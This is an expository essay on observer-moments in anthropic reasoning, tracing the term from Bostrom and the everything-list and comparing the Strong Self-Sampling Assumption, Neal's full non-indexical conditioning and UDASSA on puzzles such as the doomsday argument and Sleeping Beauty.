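# Observer-Moments: The Unit of Anthropic Reasoning

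## What an observer-moment is and where the term came from

An observer-moment is a brief stretch of one observer's experience, such as a second or a minute of someone's waking life. The term comes from anthropic reasoning, the part of philosophy and cosmology that asks what you can infer from the fact that you exist and from where and when you find yourself. Suppose you wake in a dark bedroom with no clock in reach. You know who you are, where you are and how long the night is, but not whether it is one o'clock or five. Many moments in the night would feel just like this one, and you are wondering which of them this is. Some philosophers and multiverse theorists think that much larger questions, such as how long humanity will last or how big the universe is, are problems of the same kind. They say that to answer them, you should treat your present moment, rather than your whole life, as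 drawn at random.

The usual definition of an observer-moment, "a brief time-segment of an observer", comes from *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Bostrom deliberately leaves the length open. If every observer is divided into equal segments, short enough for the problem at hand, the proportions are the same whether a segment lasts five seconds or five minutes. It is harder to define "equal", but Bostrom suggests measuring segments in subjective time, meaning the amount of thinking and experiencing that occurs. A mind running on a computer at double speed would then have twice as many observer-moments per second as the same mind at normal speed.

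Others have used the term a little differently. Hal Finney (2005), in *Re: Which is Fundamental?*, described observer-moments as "our raw experiences of the world" and the world as the hypothesis that explains them. George Levy (2005), in *What is an observer moment?*, complained of confusion over the term's meaning and proposed separating a psychological observer-moment from a physical one, which he defined as an observer's quantum state together with all the histories consistent with it.

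### The ideas behind it

In the dark bedroom, you lack indexical information, which is information about who, where or when you are, as opposed to what the world as a whole is like. A complete map of the universe, showing every person and event, could still lack a "you are here" arrow.

Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) says that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. His doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), motivates the rule with a prison of one hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, with one person in each. Most people he asked agreed that a prisoner should think his own cell is blue with 90 per cent probability. The prisoners don't need to have been assigned to cells at random. Even if they had been in the same cells since birth, 90 per cent would still be right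 for anyone who didn't know which cell was whose.

The reference class is the set from which you treat yourself as drawn. In an earlier paper, *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996), Bostrom points out that the class can be too wide. It can't include both humans and oak trees, for example, because you could not have been an oak. You also can't define the class by reference to yourself. You will always come remarkably early among "all humans born on my birthday or later", so you can't infer anything from being early. Many candidates remain, from everyone who is conscious to the few people who have thought about the doomsday argument, and Bostrom knew of no convincing way to choose among them.

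Most of these people were arguing because of the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Bostrom explains it with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You draw a ball from one urn without knowing which it is, and get number 7. The chance of that was one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so if the odds were even before, they are now 100,000 to 1 in favour of the small one. The doomsday argument replaces the balls with people, numbered in order of birth. You are roughly the sixty billionth human. If the total number of humans who will ever live is either 100 billion or 100 trillion, your rank is a thousand times more likely if the total is 100 billion. By the same reasoning, you should think early extinction much more probable than you did before.

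One way out is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. If a machine in an empty universe tosses a fair coin and creates ten people on heads or one on tails, then under the SIA, finding that you exist makes heads ten times as likely as tails. Applied to the human race, the rule multiplies the odds of the 100-trillion future by a thousand before you consider your birth rank. The doomsday shift then divides those odds by a thousand, returning them to their original value. Bostrom credits the physicist Dennis Dieks with first noticing this cancellation, but he rejects the SIA. One of his objections, which he took from Leslie, is that anyone who gave any credence to an infinite population would have to be certain of it before learning their birth rank.

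Counting runs into difficulty with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch. Jacques Mallah (2000), in *Re: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, considers a man hoping for a deer to walk past. The man knows that there is a branch with a deer and a branch without, but on an ordinary day the effective probability of a deer is about 1 per cent rather than 50. Theorists therefore give each branch a weight, called its measure, and use that instead of a simple count. They can do the same for worlds and observer-moments. Bostrom, in an exchange with Mallah (1999), in *Causation, Indexical facts & Self-sampling*, called getting the weights to agree with self-sampling "not trivial".

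### From "episodes" to "observer-moments"

Bostrom probably had the idea of observer-moments before he had the term. *Investigations* proposes replacing "individuals" with "episodes" in the reference class, because people live for different lengths of time, are awake for different amounts of it, and spend more or less of it thinking about doomsday. The change doesn't remove every ambiguity, and Bostrom left open whether a vivid stretch of consciousness should count for more than a torpid one. The proposal is hard to date exactly. The paper has a copyright date of 1996, Bostrom's thesis lists it under 1997, and the surviving web version cites a 1998 article as forthcoming, so he must have kept revising it.

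In January 1998, Wei Dai invited subscribers to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist, and put *Investigations* first on a reading list of three, in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (1998). The SIA is one answer to a question Dai suggested there, which was whether, before observing anything, we should expect the universe to have many observers, perhaps infinitely many.

On 9 June 1998 Dai wrote to the everything-list about "observer-instants". The post, *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), calls the set of all observer-instants I and considers four candidates for a probability measure Q over it. Dai does not define the term, but he explains why he prefers to work with instants. Computing the probability that "I will observe X" requires a theory of personal identity to settle which future experiences are yours. Dai had put that off because he thought such probabilities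 were untestable: "I only have information about what I currently experience and what I remember." All the evidence a person has at any time is contained in a single instant, including its memories.

Bostrom arrived at "observer-moments" by a different route. On 12 August 1998 he was defending the doomsday argument on the Extropians list, a forum for people interested in topics such as life extension and mind uploading. A correspondent named Mark had objected that if people come to live enormously long lives and have few children, we could be halfway through all the humans who will ever be born and still have billions of years to go. In *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*, Bostrom (1998) replies that this would be interesting even if it were right, since it gives up on a future with a great many intelligent beings. He adds that in one version of the argument you should "(arguably)" count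 observer-moments, which he explains as time-segments of observers, and that in this version falling birth rates do little to avoid the conclusion.

For example, suppose that sixty billion people have lived so far, for an average of fifty years each, and that sixty billion more will be born and live a million years each. You would be in the middle of human history by birth order. But everyone up to now would account for only three trillion of about 60,000 trillion years of human experience, or about one part in twenty thousand. By that measure you would again be extremely early, and the doomsday reasoning would apply as before.

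No use of "observer-moments" before the August post has been found, but the term may not have originated there. Bostrom puts it in quotation marks and defines it, as writers do both with new terms and with existing ones their readers may not know.

Mark asked why age should matter. Bostrom admitted that he wasn't sure it did, and replied on 13 August 1998 with a thought experiment. Suppose you have ten minutes of amnesia every morning for a year. During one of these spells, somebody asks you to bet on what day of the week it is. You have no clue, so you give each day a probability of 1/7. You are then asked to bet on whether it is *not* Sunday, and by addition you give that a probability of 6/7. As Bostrom sees it, you are comparing two intervals, Sunday and the rest of the week, and judging the second to be six times as probable because it is six times as long. You have begun assigning probabilities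 to stretches of time. He thought it was easy to see how to extend this practice to the doomsday argument, with all the experience there will ever be in place of the week.

The example has only one person in it, so a rule about which *observer* you are doesn't help, yet 1/7 is plainly a sensible answer. Uncertainty about when you are therefore needs its own treatment. Whether the example justifies the doomsday argument is less clear. A week always has seven days, whereas the doomsday argument compares futures that contain different amounts of experience, and Bostrom's thesis later traced its paradoxes to cases where that total varies between hypotheses. The example also doesn't quite isolate duration. The rest of the week has six times as many forgetful mornings as Sunday, so someone who counted awakenings and ignored their length would place the same bets.

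Mark then argued that if longer stretches of time carry more probability, he was more likely to be inhabiting a long-lived body than a short-lived one, so he was probably the human who would one day upload himself and take over the universe. Bostrom replied that the same reasoning makes you more likely to be at a late stage of that long life. Given that you find yourself at an early stage, you are no more likely than anyone else to be the future superbeing, and your being here now might even be evidence that there won't be one.

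### The Strong Self-Sampling Assumption

On 4 April 1999, in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, Bostrom (1999) quoted Dai's phrase "total measure of observer-instants". Dai had explained it as the fraction of the universe, over its entire history, that consists of observers. Bostrom asked how to define such a fraction if both the observers and the universe are infinite. On 13 April he introduced the SSA to the everything-list under that name, still as a rule about observers.

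*Re: QTI, SSI* (1999), posted to the same list on 18 May 1999, gave the rule for moments its name. It suggested distinguishing a "Strong Self-Sampling Assumption", which is like the SSA but refers to observer-instants. The writer objected to "observer" mainly because the word brings in the concept of identity, and less because it's hard to say what counts as one. I am the same observer today as yesterday, so if I call myself a random sample of observers, I treat a lifetime of experience as a single item. On the strong version, I regard myself as freshly selected at each moment. The moment may include memories of a whole life, but those memories do not tie its probability to that of the moment a second ago. The writer expected this to matter most in the list's exotic cases of quantum suicide and duplicating machines.

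This reason is close to the one Dai gave the year before, but quite different from Bostrom's. Bostrom wanted moments because lives differ in length. A philosopher could accept that and still think it is fine to sample persons, as long as longer lives get more weight. The May post goes further and rejects any assumption about persons.

The archive hides the sender of the May post. It wasn't Bostrom, because the post discusses him in the third person and credits him only with conceiving and naming the plain SSA. Two weeks later Hal (1999), in *Re: practical reasoning and strong SSA*, quoted Dai as referring to the Strong SSA "as defined by Hal and Nick". Nick is Bostrom, and Hal is almost certainly Hal Finney, who had been discussing the doomsday argument with Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, two days after the first "observer-moments" post. Finney is therefore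 the most likely author, though the inference rests on a first name and Dai's remark. It was also fair of Dai to credit Bostrom, who had been urging people to count observer-moments on the other list nine months before the May post. The May writer mistakenly believed that Bostrom had not been thinking in terms of moments, reasoning that talk of "my" birth rank assumes one observer from birth to now. The May post added the name "Strong SSA", the statement of a separate principle, and the argument from identity.

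The abbreviation SSSA and the word "observer-moment" appear together in Hal's June post, which questioned a claim of Dai's. Dai had asked a computer program for the value of pi, read 3.14159, and argued that trusting the answer depended on the Strong SSA, because his present experience would be very atypical if pi had a different value. Hal thought this was ordinary Bayesian reasoning about how seldom the program makes mistakes, and didn't see what random moments had to do with it. By 4 June a contributor to the same thread was referring to "the conventional SSSA" and comparing it with an "extra strong" version in which you might have been a rock. He argued that including rocks doesn't change the probabilities, because you rule out being anything but yourself in either case, and so the SSSA can't be a necessary foundation for them.

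Bostrom's thesis, which his examiners approved on 3 July 2000, brought the principle into academic philosophy. Under this principle, every observer at every moment should reason as if their present observer-moment were a random sample from all observer-moments. The motive is the same as in *Investigations*, that different people live, are awake and think for different lengths of time. Bostrom introduces the SSSA as "something we can call" by that name and credits nobody for it at that point. His acknowledgements thank Finney and Dai, among some twenty people, for their input in the project.

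Members of the everything-list soon credited Bostrom. Mallah thought the underlying idea was not new and claimed to have read it in Hugh Everett, the originator of many-worlds, but he checked and conceded that Bostrom had brought the term "SSA" to the list. Russell Standish (2000), in *Re: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, credited Bostrom's SSSA with introducing self-sampling over observer-moments. Nobody in that exchange mentions the May 1999 post.

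*Anthropic Bias* (2002) established the wording that later writers quote. It differs from the thesis's first statement only in the phrase "in its reference class", which describes the observer-moments from which your present one is a random sample. The reference class belongs to the observer-moment, not the person, so the same person may have one reference class before learning some fact and a different one after.

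## Bostrom's view: reason as a random observer-moment

The Strong Self-Sampling Assumption is the rule that you should treat your present observer-moment as a random sample from its reference class. Bostrom's first illustration of it in *Observation Selection Theory* is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He comes into existence in Room 1, stays there for two hours, and then spends one hour in Room 2, where he dies. He can't retain memories for any length of time, but posters in both rooms explain the whole arrangement. Two thirds of his moments occur in Room 1, so at every moment he should give Room 1 a probability of 2/3. As in Bostrom's 1998 amnesia example, a rule about which observer you are doesn't help, because he is the only observer.

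The answer is the same whether you divide Mr. Amnesiac's time into five-minute moments (24 in Room 1 and 12 in Room 2) or five-second ones (1,440 and 720). But the moments must all be the same length. If you divided his time in Room 1 into ten-minute moments and his time in Room 2 into five-minute ones, you would get twelve in each room, and a probability of 1/2 for each.

Bostrom gives the same answer when two forgetful people occupy the rooms in the dark, one in Room 1 for two hours and the other in Room 2 for one hour. Counting people would make the rooms equally likely, but counting moments still gives 2/3 for Room 1. To support this, he imagines that they have to bet every five minutes on which room they are in. Odds of two to one are then fair because the person in Room 1 places twice as many bets. But if each person bet only once, even odds would be fair, so the betting supports 2/3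 only if you already think each moment should count separately.

### The incubator

In both of these cases, the number of moments is known in advance. Bostrom used a thought experiment called Incubator, version III, for the troublesome cases, where the number depends on which hypothesis is true. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it creates only the black-bearded one. Everyone knows the set-up. They spend an hour in the dark, not knowing their beard colour, then an hour with the lights on and a mirror, and then they die. If each person has one moment per hour, there are four moments on heads and two on tails.

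Suppose the lights come on and you see that you have a black beard. If all the moments are in one reference class, the fraction in which someone sees his own black beard is one in four on heads and one in two on tails. Tails makes your observation twice as likely, so you should give heads a probability of 1/3. This is a small version of the doomsday argument. The black-bearded man exists either way and concludes that he is probably alone, much as the sixty billionth human concludes that not many more will follow.

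Bostrom then tries dividing the moments into three classes, one for moments in the dark, one for moments of seeing a black beard, and one for the moment of seeing a white beard. If you see a black beard, everyone in your class sees one however the coin fell, so you learn nothing about the coin and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. He argues that this grouping isn't arbitrary, because the moments differ in the information they contain about the coin. In the dark, the probability of heads is 1/2 whichever grouping you use, so he hasn't implicitly assumed the SIA.

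An obvious objection is that the man should assign tails a probability of 2/3 once the lights come on and he sees that his beard is black. While still in the dark, he can reason that his beard is certainly black if the coin fell tails and has an even chance of being black if it fell heads, so the probability of tails given a black beard is 2/3.

Bostrom says that the man needn't, because he has lost information as well as gained it. In the dark he knew "this is an early moment", which is no longer true. The thought "this moment has a black beard" has also changed its meaning, because "this" now picks out a different moment. The ordinary rule for updating beliefs would apply if learning the colour of his beard were the only change. Bostrom claims only that this removes an argument for 2/3, not that it proves 1/2 is right.

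I think most people would still find the result uncomfortable, and there is a way to make the discomfort precise.

In the dark, the man should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on tails and is cancelled if his beard is white. Once he has seen that his beard is black, he should be willing to sell the same bet for 55 cents. A black-bearded man who does both loses five cents whether the coin landed heads or tails, and he could have predicted this. In a later summary of the theory, Bostrom (2005) maintained that it only appears to violate the Bayesian rule for updating.

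The separate classes matter because a single wide one leads to strange conclusions. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, imagines Adam and Eve knowing that a pregnancy would lead to billions of descendants. It would then be so improbable for them to be the first two humans that they can put the risk of pregnancy below one in a billion. By the same reasoning, Adam can firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past the cave, and then expect the deer to appear.

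If the couple's moments of not yet knowing form their own class, neither conclusion follows, since those moments are typical of their class whether or not billions of people come later. You can reject the doomsday argument in the same way, by leaving the moments of people in the distant future out of your class. But Bostrom doesn't say you must, and anyone willing to accept the conclusion about Adam and Eve can keep using a class that contains every observer-moment.

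### The Observation Equation

Bostrom put all this into a general formula, the Observation Equation. To use it, take your total evidence and consider every possible observer-moment that has that evidence, in every world that might be the actual one. Each of these moments contributes the prior probability of its world, divided by the number of moments in that world that share its reference class. The probability of a hypothesis is the sum of the contributions from worlds where it is true, divided by the sum of all the contributions. In symbols:

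$$P_\alpha(h \mid e) = \frac{1}{\gamma} \sum_{\sigma \in \Omega_h \cap \Omega_e} \frac{P_\alpha(w_\sigma)}{|\Omega_\sigma \cap \Omega(w_\sigma)|}$$

Here α is the moment doing the reasoning, *h* is the hypothesis and *e* is the evidence. The sum runs over every possible moment σ of which both *h* and *e* are true. The world containing σ is $w_\sigma$, the moments in that world are $\Omega(w_\sigma)$, and the moments in σ's reference class are $\Omega_\sigma$. The constant γ makes the probabilities add up to one, and is the same sum taken over all the moments of which *e* is true. The 2005 paper puts α's reference class in the denominator instead of σ's, but the result is the same because moments with the same total evidence always share a class.

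In the incubator, with a single reference class, the moment of seeing a black beard contributes 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 on heads and 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/8 ÷ 3/8 = 1/3. With separate classes, the moment contributes 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2 on either outcome, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

Dividing by the number of moments prevents the equation from assuming the SIA. Bostrom points out that without this step, a world would become more probable just by containing more observers or longer-lived ones. He also says that moments outside your reference class have the same status as rocks, which exist but aren't things you might have turned out to be. A variant of the equation, which many-worlds theorists need, gives some moments more weight than others.

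The equation breaks down if a world contains infinitely many moments in your class, because you would be dividing by infinity. To fix this, Bostrom suggests counting the moments within some distance of you and seeing what value the proportion approaches as the distance grows. But sometimes it doesn't approach any value. He describes an observer who sees one thing for a day, another for two days, the first again for four days, the second for eight, and so on forever. The proportion of time spent on the first thing keeps moving between about one third and two thirds, and there is no obvious answer to how likely the observer is to be seeing it now.

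### Why the class can't be too narrow

Bostrom rejects narrowing the class as far as possible, to include only the moments that you couldn't tell apart from your own, because this would make some scientific theories impossible to test. The rule is otherwise appealing if narrowing the class gets rid of the paradoxes, since it is simple and not arbitrary.

Bostrom's reason is the problem of freak observers. In a large enough universe, black holes and random fluctuations of matter will occasionally produce a brain in any possible state, including that of a scientist who has just measured something incorrectly. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation, the faint afterglow of the early universe, at about 2.7 kelvin. Suppose a rival theory puts it at 3.1 kelvin. If the universe is big enough, both theories imply that somebody observes 2.7, but on the rival theory only deluded observers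 do. To count your measurement as evidence, you need to compare yourself with observers who see something else.

The narrowest class rules out that comparison. If a world contains *n* moments with exactly your evidence, each contributes the world's prior probability divided by *n*, so together they contribute the whole prior. Every world in which anyone has your evidence therefore keeps its prior probability.

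A thought experiment called Blackbeards and Whitebeards shows the same thing on a small scale. Two theories start out equally likely, and on both there are three people in three rooms. On the first theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You have a black beard and can't see into the other rooms. If your reference class contains only people with black beards, the first theory's probability stays at 1/2. If it contains all three people, having a black beard is twice as likely on the first theory, so its probability rises to 2/3. Bostrom thinks 2/3 is clearly right, for the same reason that a measurement of 2.7 kelvin is evidence for the theory that predicts it.

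However, Bostrom explains in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of the book, that the class only needs to be widened to include moments slightly different from yours. On the correct theory, ordinary observers cluster around the true temperature, while freak observers are scattered thinly over every possible experience, so even a slightly wider class is enough to reveal the difference.

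Bostrom uses this to separate good anthropic arguments from bad ones. With almost any reasonable reference class, you should conclude that you aren't a freak observer, so that conclusion is solid. The doomsday argument works only with a reference class that includes people in the far future, who may have very different concerns and even different kinds of brain, so a reasonable person can reject the argument. Bostrom allows that it has more force against a future full of people in states very like ours than against a long future of any kind.

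### Sleeping Beauty

The same chapter applies the equation to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about memory loss. On Sunday, experimenters tell Beauty that they will put her to sleep, wake her on Monday morning without saying what day it is, tell her in the afternoon that it is Monday, and put her to sleep again. Then they will toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they will erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes not knowing the day, how likely should she think it is that the coin lands heads?

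Some philosophers say 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty always knew she would wake up at least once. Others say 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Bostrom thinks the question is incomplete, because the answer depends on Beauty's reference class and on who else exists.

If her class contains only the awakenings on which she doesn't know the day, she should say 1/2, because she has the same evidence at each of them and at least one is sure to happen. Suppose instead that she is the only person in the world, and that her class contains all her waking moments, including Sunday and Monday afternoon. On heads, one of her three moments is an uncertain awakening. On tails, two of her four are. The equation then gives heads 2/5. If her class also includes the moments of a great many other people, the uncertain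 awakenings make up about twice as large a share of it on tails as on heads, and the answer approaches 1/3.

Bostrom thinks this respects both intuitions. People who say 1/3 are imagining a long series of experiments, where the other experiments supply the extra observer-moments, while people who say 1/2 are imagining a single experiment. This explains the disagreement rather well, but it also means that Beauty's credence in heads can depend on how many other people she counts as relevantly like herself.

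### Objections to the reference class

Bostrom never gives a rule for choosing the reference class, and he suspects that there isn't one. He considered recommending whichever rule would make the largest expected fraction of the observer-moments using it correct, but calculating that fraction requires probabilities that depend on the rule. He expects some subjectivity to remain and compares it to the choice of ordinary prior probabilities, where many philosophers already accept that reasonable people can differ.

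The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects the comparison between reference classes and priors. He argues that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a choice of reference class expresses, if anything, an ethical judgement. Suppose our descendants will have computers implanted in their brains before they colonise the galaxy. Whether you count them as human could then change how likely you think they are to colonise it, which Neal finds ridiculous. Brian Tomasik similarly objects in Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that the classes don't correspond to anything physically real.

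Bostrom's robustness test, under which we should distrust any conclusion that depends on the choice of reference class, is a partial answer. But his comparison of reference classes with priors seems weaker than he suggests. People with different priors usually move closer to agreement as evidence accumulates, and it is hard to see what evidence could do this for two people who disagree about whether their distant descendants belong in their reference class.

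Neal also argues against narrow classes. He gives Beauty a companion, the Prince. The experimenters wake him on both days however the coin lands, and erase his memory of Monday, as they do hers. If the Prince wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because she is certain to be awake if the coin landed tails, but has only an even chance of being awake if it landed heads. Beauty is in the same room and knows everything he knows, yet she will say 1/2 if her class contains only her own awakenings. If they share a class that contains just the two of them, they agree on 2/5, and they get close to 1/3 only if the class also includes many other people. This seems a serious problem for anyone who defends 1/2 by choosing a narrow class.

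Neal's own method, full non-indexical conditioning, uses no reference classes. You take everything you know and remember, down to the most trivial detail, and work out how likely it is under each theory that *someone* with exactly those memories exists, ignoring the fact that this someone is you. When Beauty wakes up, for example, she might notice a fly crawling up the wall. If the coin landed tails, she wakes twice, so that exact experience has two chances to happen. Tails is therefore twice as likely as heads, and the probability of heads is 1/3.

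In the incubator, the method gives heads a probability of 2/3 while you are in the dark, because two people give two chances for someone to have your exact memories. The probability falls to 1/2 once you see that your beard is black. Bostrom also gives 1/2 at that point, but this method reaches it by ordinary updating, and nobody can guarantee a profit by betting with you before and after you see your beard. The method also removes the doomsday shift.

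Neal's method requires accepting roughly what the SIA implies, since he shows that it matches a combination of the SSA and the SIA unless the universe is enormous. Bostrom's main objection to the SIA is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. In Neal's version, one theory predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and another predicts about ten, and ordinary evidence doesn't favour either. The philosopher says the first is a trillion times more likely, and no realistic experiment could change his mind. Neal accepts this kind of reasoning when the theories differ on how densely observers are spread through a universe of a given size. When they differ on the size of the universe, he thinks the story is too extreme to draw any conclusion from.

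Neal also restricts his method to universes that probably don't contain two people with exactly the same memories. In a bigger universe, someone almost certainly has your memories under every theory, and the problem of freak observers returns. Tomasik also thinks the method works well in small finite cases but runs into trouble in a large enough multiverse. Bostrom designed his theory for these larger cases, so Neal has a better answer to Sleeping Beauty but not a full replacement for Bostrom's theory.

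Marc Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, doubts that this reasoning should involve observers at all. In an example he takes from Leslie, three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know the date, you should bet on the later century. Burock replaces the people with green balls, three in one group and five thousand in another. If you have a ball and don't know which group it came from, you will bet on the larger group, at the same odds of 5,000 to 3. He concludes that the real difficulty is assigning probabilities without being told how the selection was made, and that this has nothing special to do with observers.

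Bostrom could accept much of this, since a rule for observer-moments may well be one case of a more general rule. Burock's other objection is more fundamental. He says experiences are private, so nobody can identify the moments in other people that match their own and collect them into a set. He adds that if the moments really are indistinguishable, probability theory doesn't justify counting them as separate outcomes. This second claim seems too strong. Even if the five thousand green balls look exactly alike, the bet on the larger group depends on counting them. Mr. Amnesiac's moments may feel alike too, but anyone outside with a clock could tell that he spent two hours in one room and one in the other.

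## The everything-list view: weight each moment by its measure

Bostrom's rule depends on counting the moments in each world. Members of the everything-list couldn't do that, because they assumed that all possible universes exist, which makes the number of moments infinite. You can't be equally likely to be any one of infinitely many things. If each had the same nonzero probability, the total would be infinite, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero. Dai told Bostrom in April 1999 that this was a simple matter of logic. The universe may well contain infinitely many observers, but then some must have more weight than others.

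The four weightings in Dai's post of June 1998 all use the universal prior. If you write a computer program by tossing a coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0, you have a 1 in 2^*n* chance of producing any particular program of *n* bits, so you are much more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one. The universal prior of an object is the chance that a computer running your random program will output that object. It is high for a string of a million zeros, which a very short program can print, and almost always tiny for a string of a million random digits.

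Dai's simplest way of using this was to give every moment the full universal prior of its world. A world with a billion moments would then have a billion times the total weight of an equally simple world with one, much as under the SIA. He rejected this immediately because very simple worlds crammed with observers would outweigh everything else. He also considered dividing each world's prior equally among its moments, as Bostrom's Observation Equation later did. That approach has the same trouble with infinite worlds as the equation, and it depends on what counts as an observer. If insects count, everyone else's share goes down.

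Dai's other two proposals leave out worlds and apply the universal prior directly to the moment, encoded as a string of bits. They differ in whether the probability belongs to the string or to the programs that print it, but both give the same probability that you are having any given experience now. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, adopted this approach and named it after its two parts, the universal distribution (another name for the universal prior) and the absolute self-sampling assumption. The latter is the rule that you should treat your present moment as drawn from all observer-moments according to their measure. Later writers usually call the combination UDASSA.

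### Making a universe and finding someone in it

A moment of human experience is complicated. Finney guessed that a full description of one would take at least gigabytes, so it isn't obvious how a short program could print it. His answer, which he credited to Dai, was that the shortest program probably has two parts. The first part generates an entire universe from its laws and starting conditions. The second goes to the right place and time in that universe, reads the activity of one brain, and prints it in a standard format. If the first part is *n* bits long and the second is *m* bits long, the chance of producing both by tossing a coin is

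$$\frac{1}{2^n} \times \frac{1}{2^m} = \frac{1}{2^{n+m}}$$

This is how much that universe contributes to the moment's measure. The full measure is the sum of the contributions from every universe in which the moment occurs. Some of these universes differ from ours only in a distant galaxy, and in others you are a simulation.

The second program can be short. Each bit halves the region left to search, and Finney estimated that about 300 bits would narrow the visible universe down to a piece of space the size of a brain. He thought the whole finding program might take fewer than 1,000 bits. A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so a program that makes a universe and finds you in it can be far shorter than one that spells out your experience. On this theory, you are also very unlikely to be a lone brain with nothing around it, because a program for a lone brain would have to include everything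 in the brain.

A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is one of the shortest there are, and since any moment can be encoded as a number, it will eventually print yours. If moments received the full weight of their world, you would have to conclude that you are probably a number in a counting program. Dai probably had such programs in mind when he complained about "counting worlds". With his two programs, *n* is tiny but *m* is enormous, because you can only find your number by specifying it, which takes as many bits as describing the moment from scratch. The counting program therefore contributes almost nothing. The same reasoning deals with an old puzzle about crystals. You can match the vibrating atoms to any pattern, including a conscious brain, by choosing which vibrations to look at, but your instructions for choosing them would have to contain the whole pattern.

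Small differences in *m* greatly change a moment's measure. If two moments occur in the same universe and one takes 10 fewer bits to find, it has 2^10, or 1,024, times the measure of the other. According to Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*, an odd consequence is that people near an easily described landmark would have more measure than everyone else, though they wouldn't feel any different.

Rice also applies the theory to Sleeping Beauty. If each of her three possible awakenings takes the same number of bits to find, the probability of heads is 1/3. But suppose it takes one bit to specify how the coin landed and, on tails, a second bit to specify Monday or Tuesday. Each tails awakening then has half the measure of the heads awakening, and the answer is 1/2. Rice isn't sure which description is right. People who disagreed about Beauty's reference class could easily disagree about this too.

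### Fast minds, slow minds and copies

Big, slow things are easier to find than small, fast ones. Suppose a moment in your brain lasts a tenth of a second, and you move your mind to a computer that runs a thousand times faster, so the same moment lasts a ten-thousandth of a second. There are a thousand times as many points in history where it could be, so it takes about ten more bits to find and has about a thousandth of the measure. Making the computer smaller has a similar effect.

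Finney was inclined to accept this, and thought that uploading yourself to a tiny, very fast computer might be like taking a large risk of dying. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), he used the idea to predict that, if such minds ever become possible, we are unlikely to find ourselves among them unless there are enough of them to make up for their low measure.

This is easier to reconcile than it seems with Bostrom's suggestion that a faster computer produces more observer-moments per second. In the example, the fast mind has a thousand times as many moments per hour, each with about a thousandth of the measure, so an hour on the computer adds up to about as much as an hour in the brain, if the two are the same size. Bostrom and Finney disagree about how much a given amount of experience counts. The fast mind could live through eighty years of experience in about a month.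 Bostrom would count that as a full lifetime, while on Finney's view it has only a month's worth of measure. But if the computer kept running for eighty years, the upload would have lost nothing overall, so Finney's comparison with death seems too strong.

*The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* (Leuenberger, 2021) similarly argues that the material running a mind affects how much experience it has, and that a realistic digital copy of a brain would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the original.

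Finney also held that "copies count", even exact ones, because every copy gives programs another way to output the same moment. A thousand copies scattered around a universe would have about a thousand times the measure of one. But the increase depends on how you make the copies. Christiano (2011), who arrived at the same theory independently in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, imagines splitting a computer two atoms thick into two computers one atom thick, each running the same simulated mind. There are now twice as many copies, but each takes one more bit to specify, so the total measure stays the same. The thick computer therefore had twice the measure of a thin one.

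Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, reaches a different conclusion about a similar case. A computer made of copper wires is running a conscious program. You slide a thin sheet of insulation down the length of every wire and component, then pull the two halves apart. Bostrom argues that there is one experience before you insert the insulation and two afterwards. Pulling the halves apart makes no difference, because they are already independent, in that each would carry out its own computation if you gave them different inputs. Inserting the insulation therefore doubles Bostrom's count but leaves Christiano's total unchanged. Bostrom also thinks that some systems with unreliable parts produce a fraction of an experience.

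### Does running a program again add anything?

Finney hadn't always thought that copies count. In January 1999, in a discussion with Dai, he wrote that the speed, number and medium of a program's instantiations "are irrelevant", and that all that matters is whether the program runs at all. Dai objected that if everything exists, every conscious experience would then have the same measure, which is possible only if there are finitely many experiences. Finney replied that measure could vary for other reasons, since two branches of a quantum universe might have different measures even if each existed only once.

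That April, Hal (again, almost certainly Finney) wrote that it was meaningless to ask whether a second run of a conscious program adds any consciousness. Bostrom saw several problems with this. If the program is suffering, it seems to matter whether you run it more often than you need to. If you should reason as a random observer, you need to know whether to count the second run. And if two slightly different programs produce two subjects, it would be strange if making the programs identical meant there was no fact about how many subjects there were.

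Hal answered Bostrom the same day. He said that if the sufferer can't detect the rerun, it doesn't matter. He also asked Bostrom whether he would be able to tell if the even-numbered days of his life had been run a thousand times and the odd-numbered days only once.

He wouldn't, but this doesn't settle Bostrom's second point. Suppose you have forgotten the date and wonder whether it is an even-numbered day. You should be almost certain that it is if reruns count, and about fifty-fifty if they don't. You can be in this position even if every run feels exactly the same, just as Mr. Amnesiac can favour Room 1 without noticing anything different about it.

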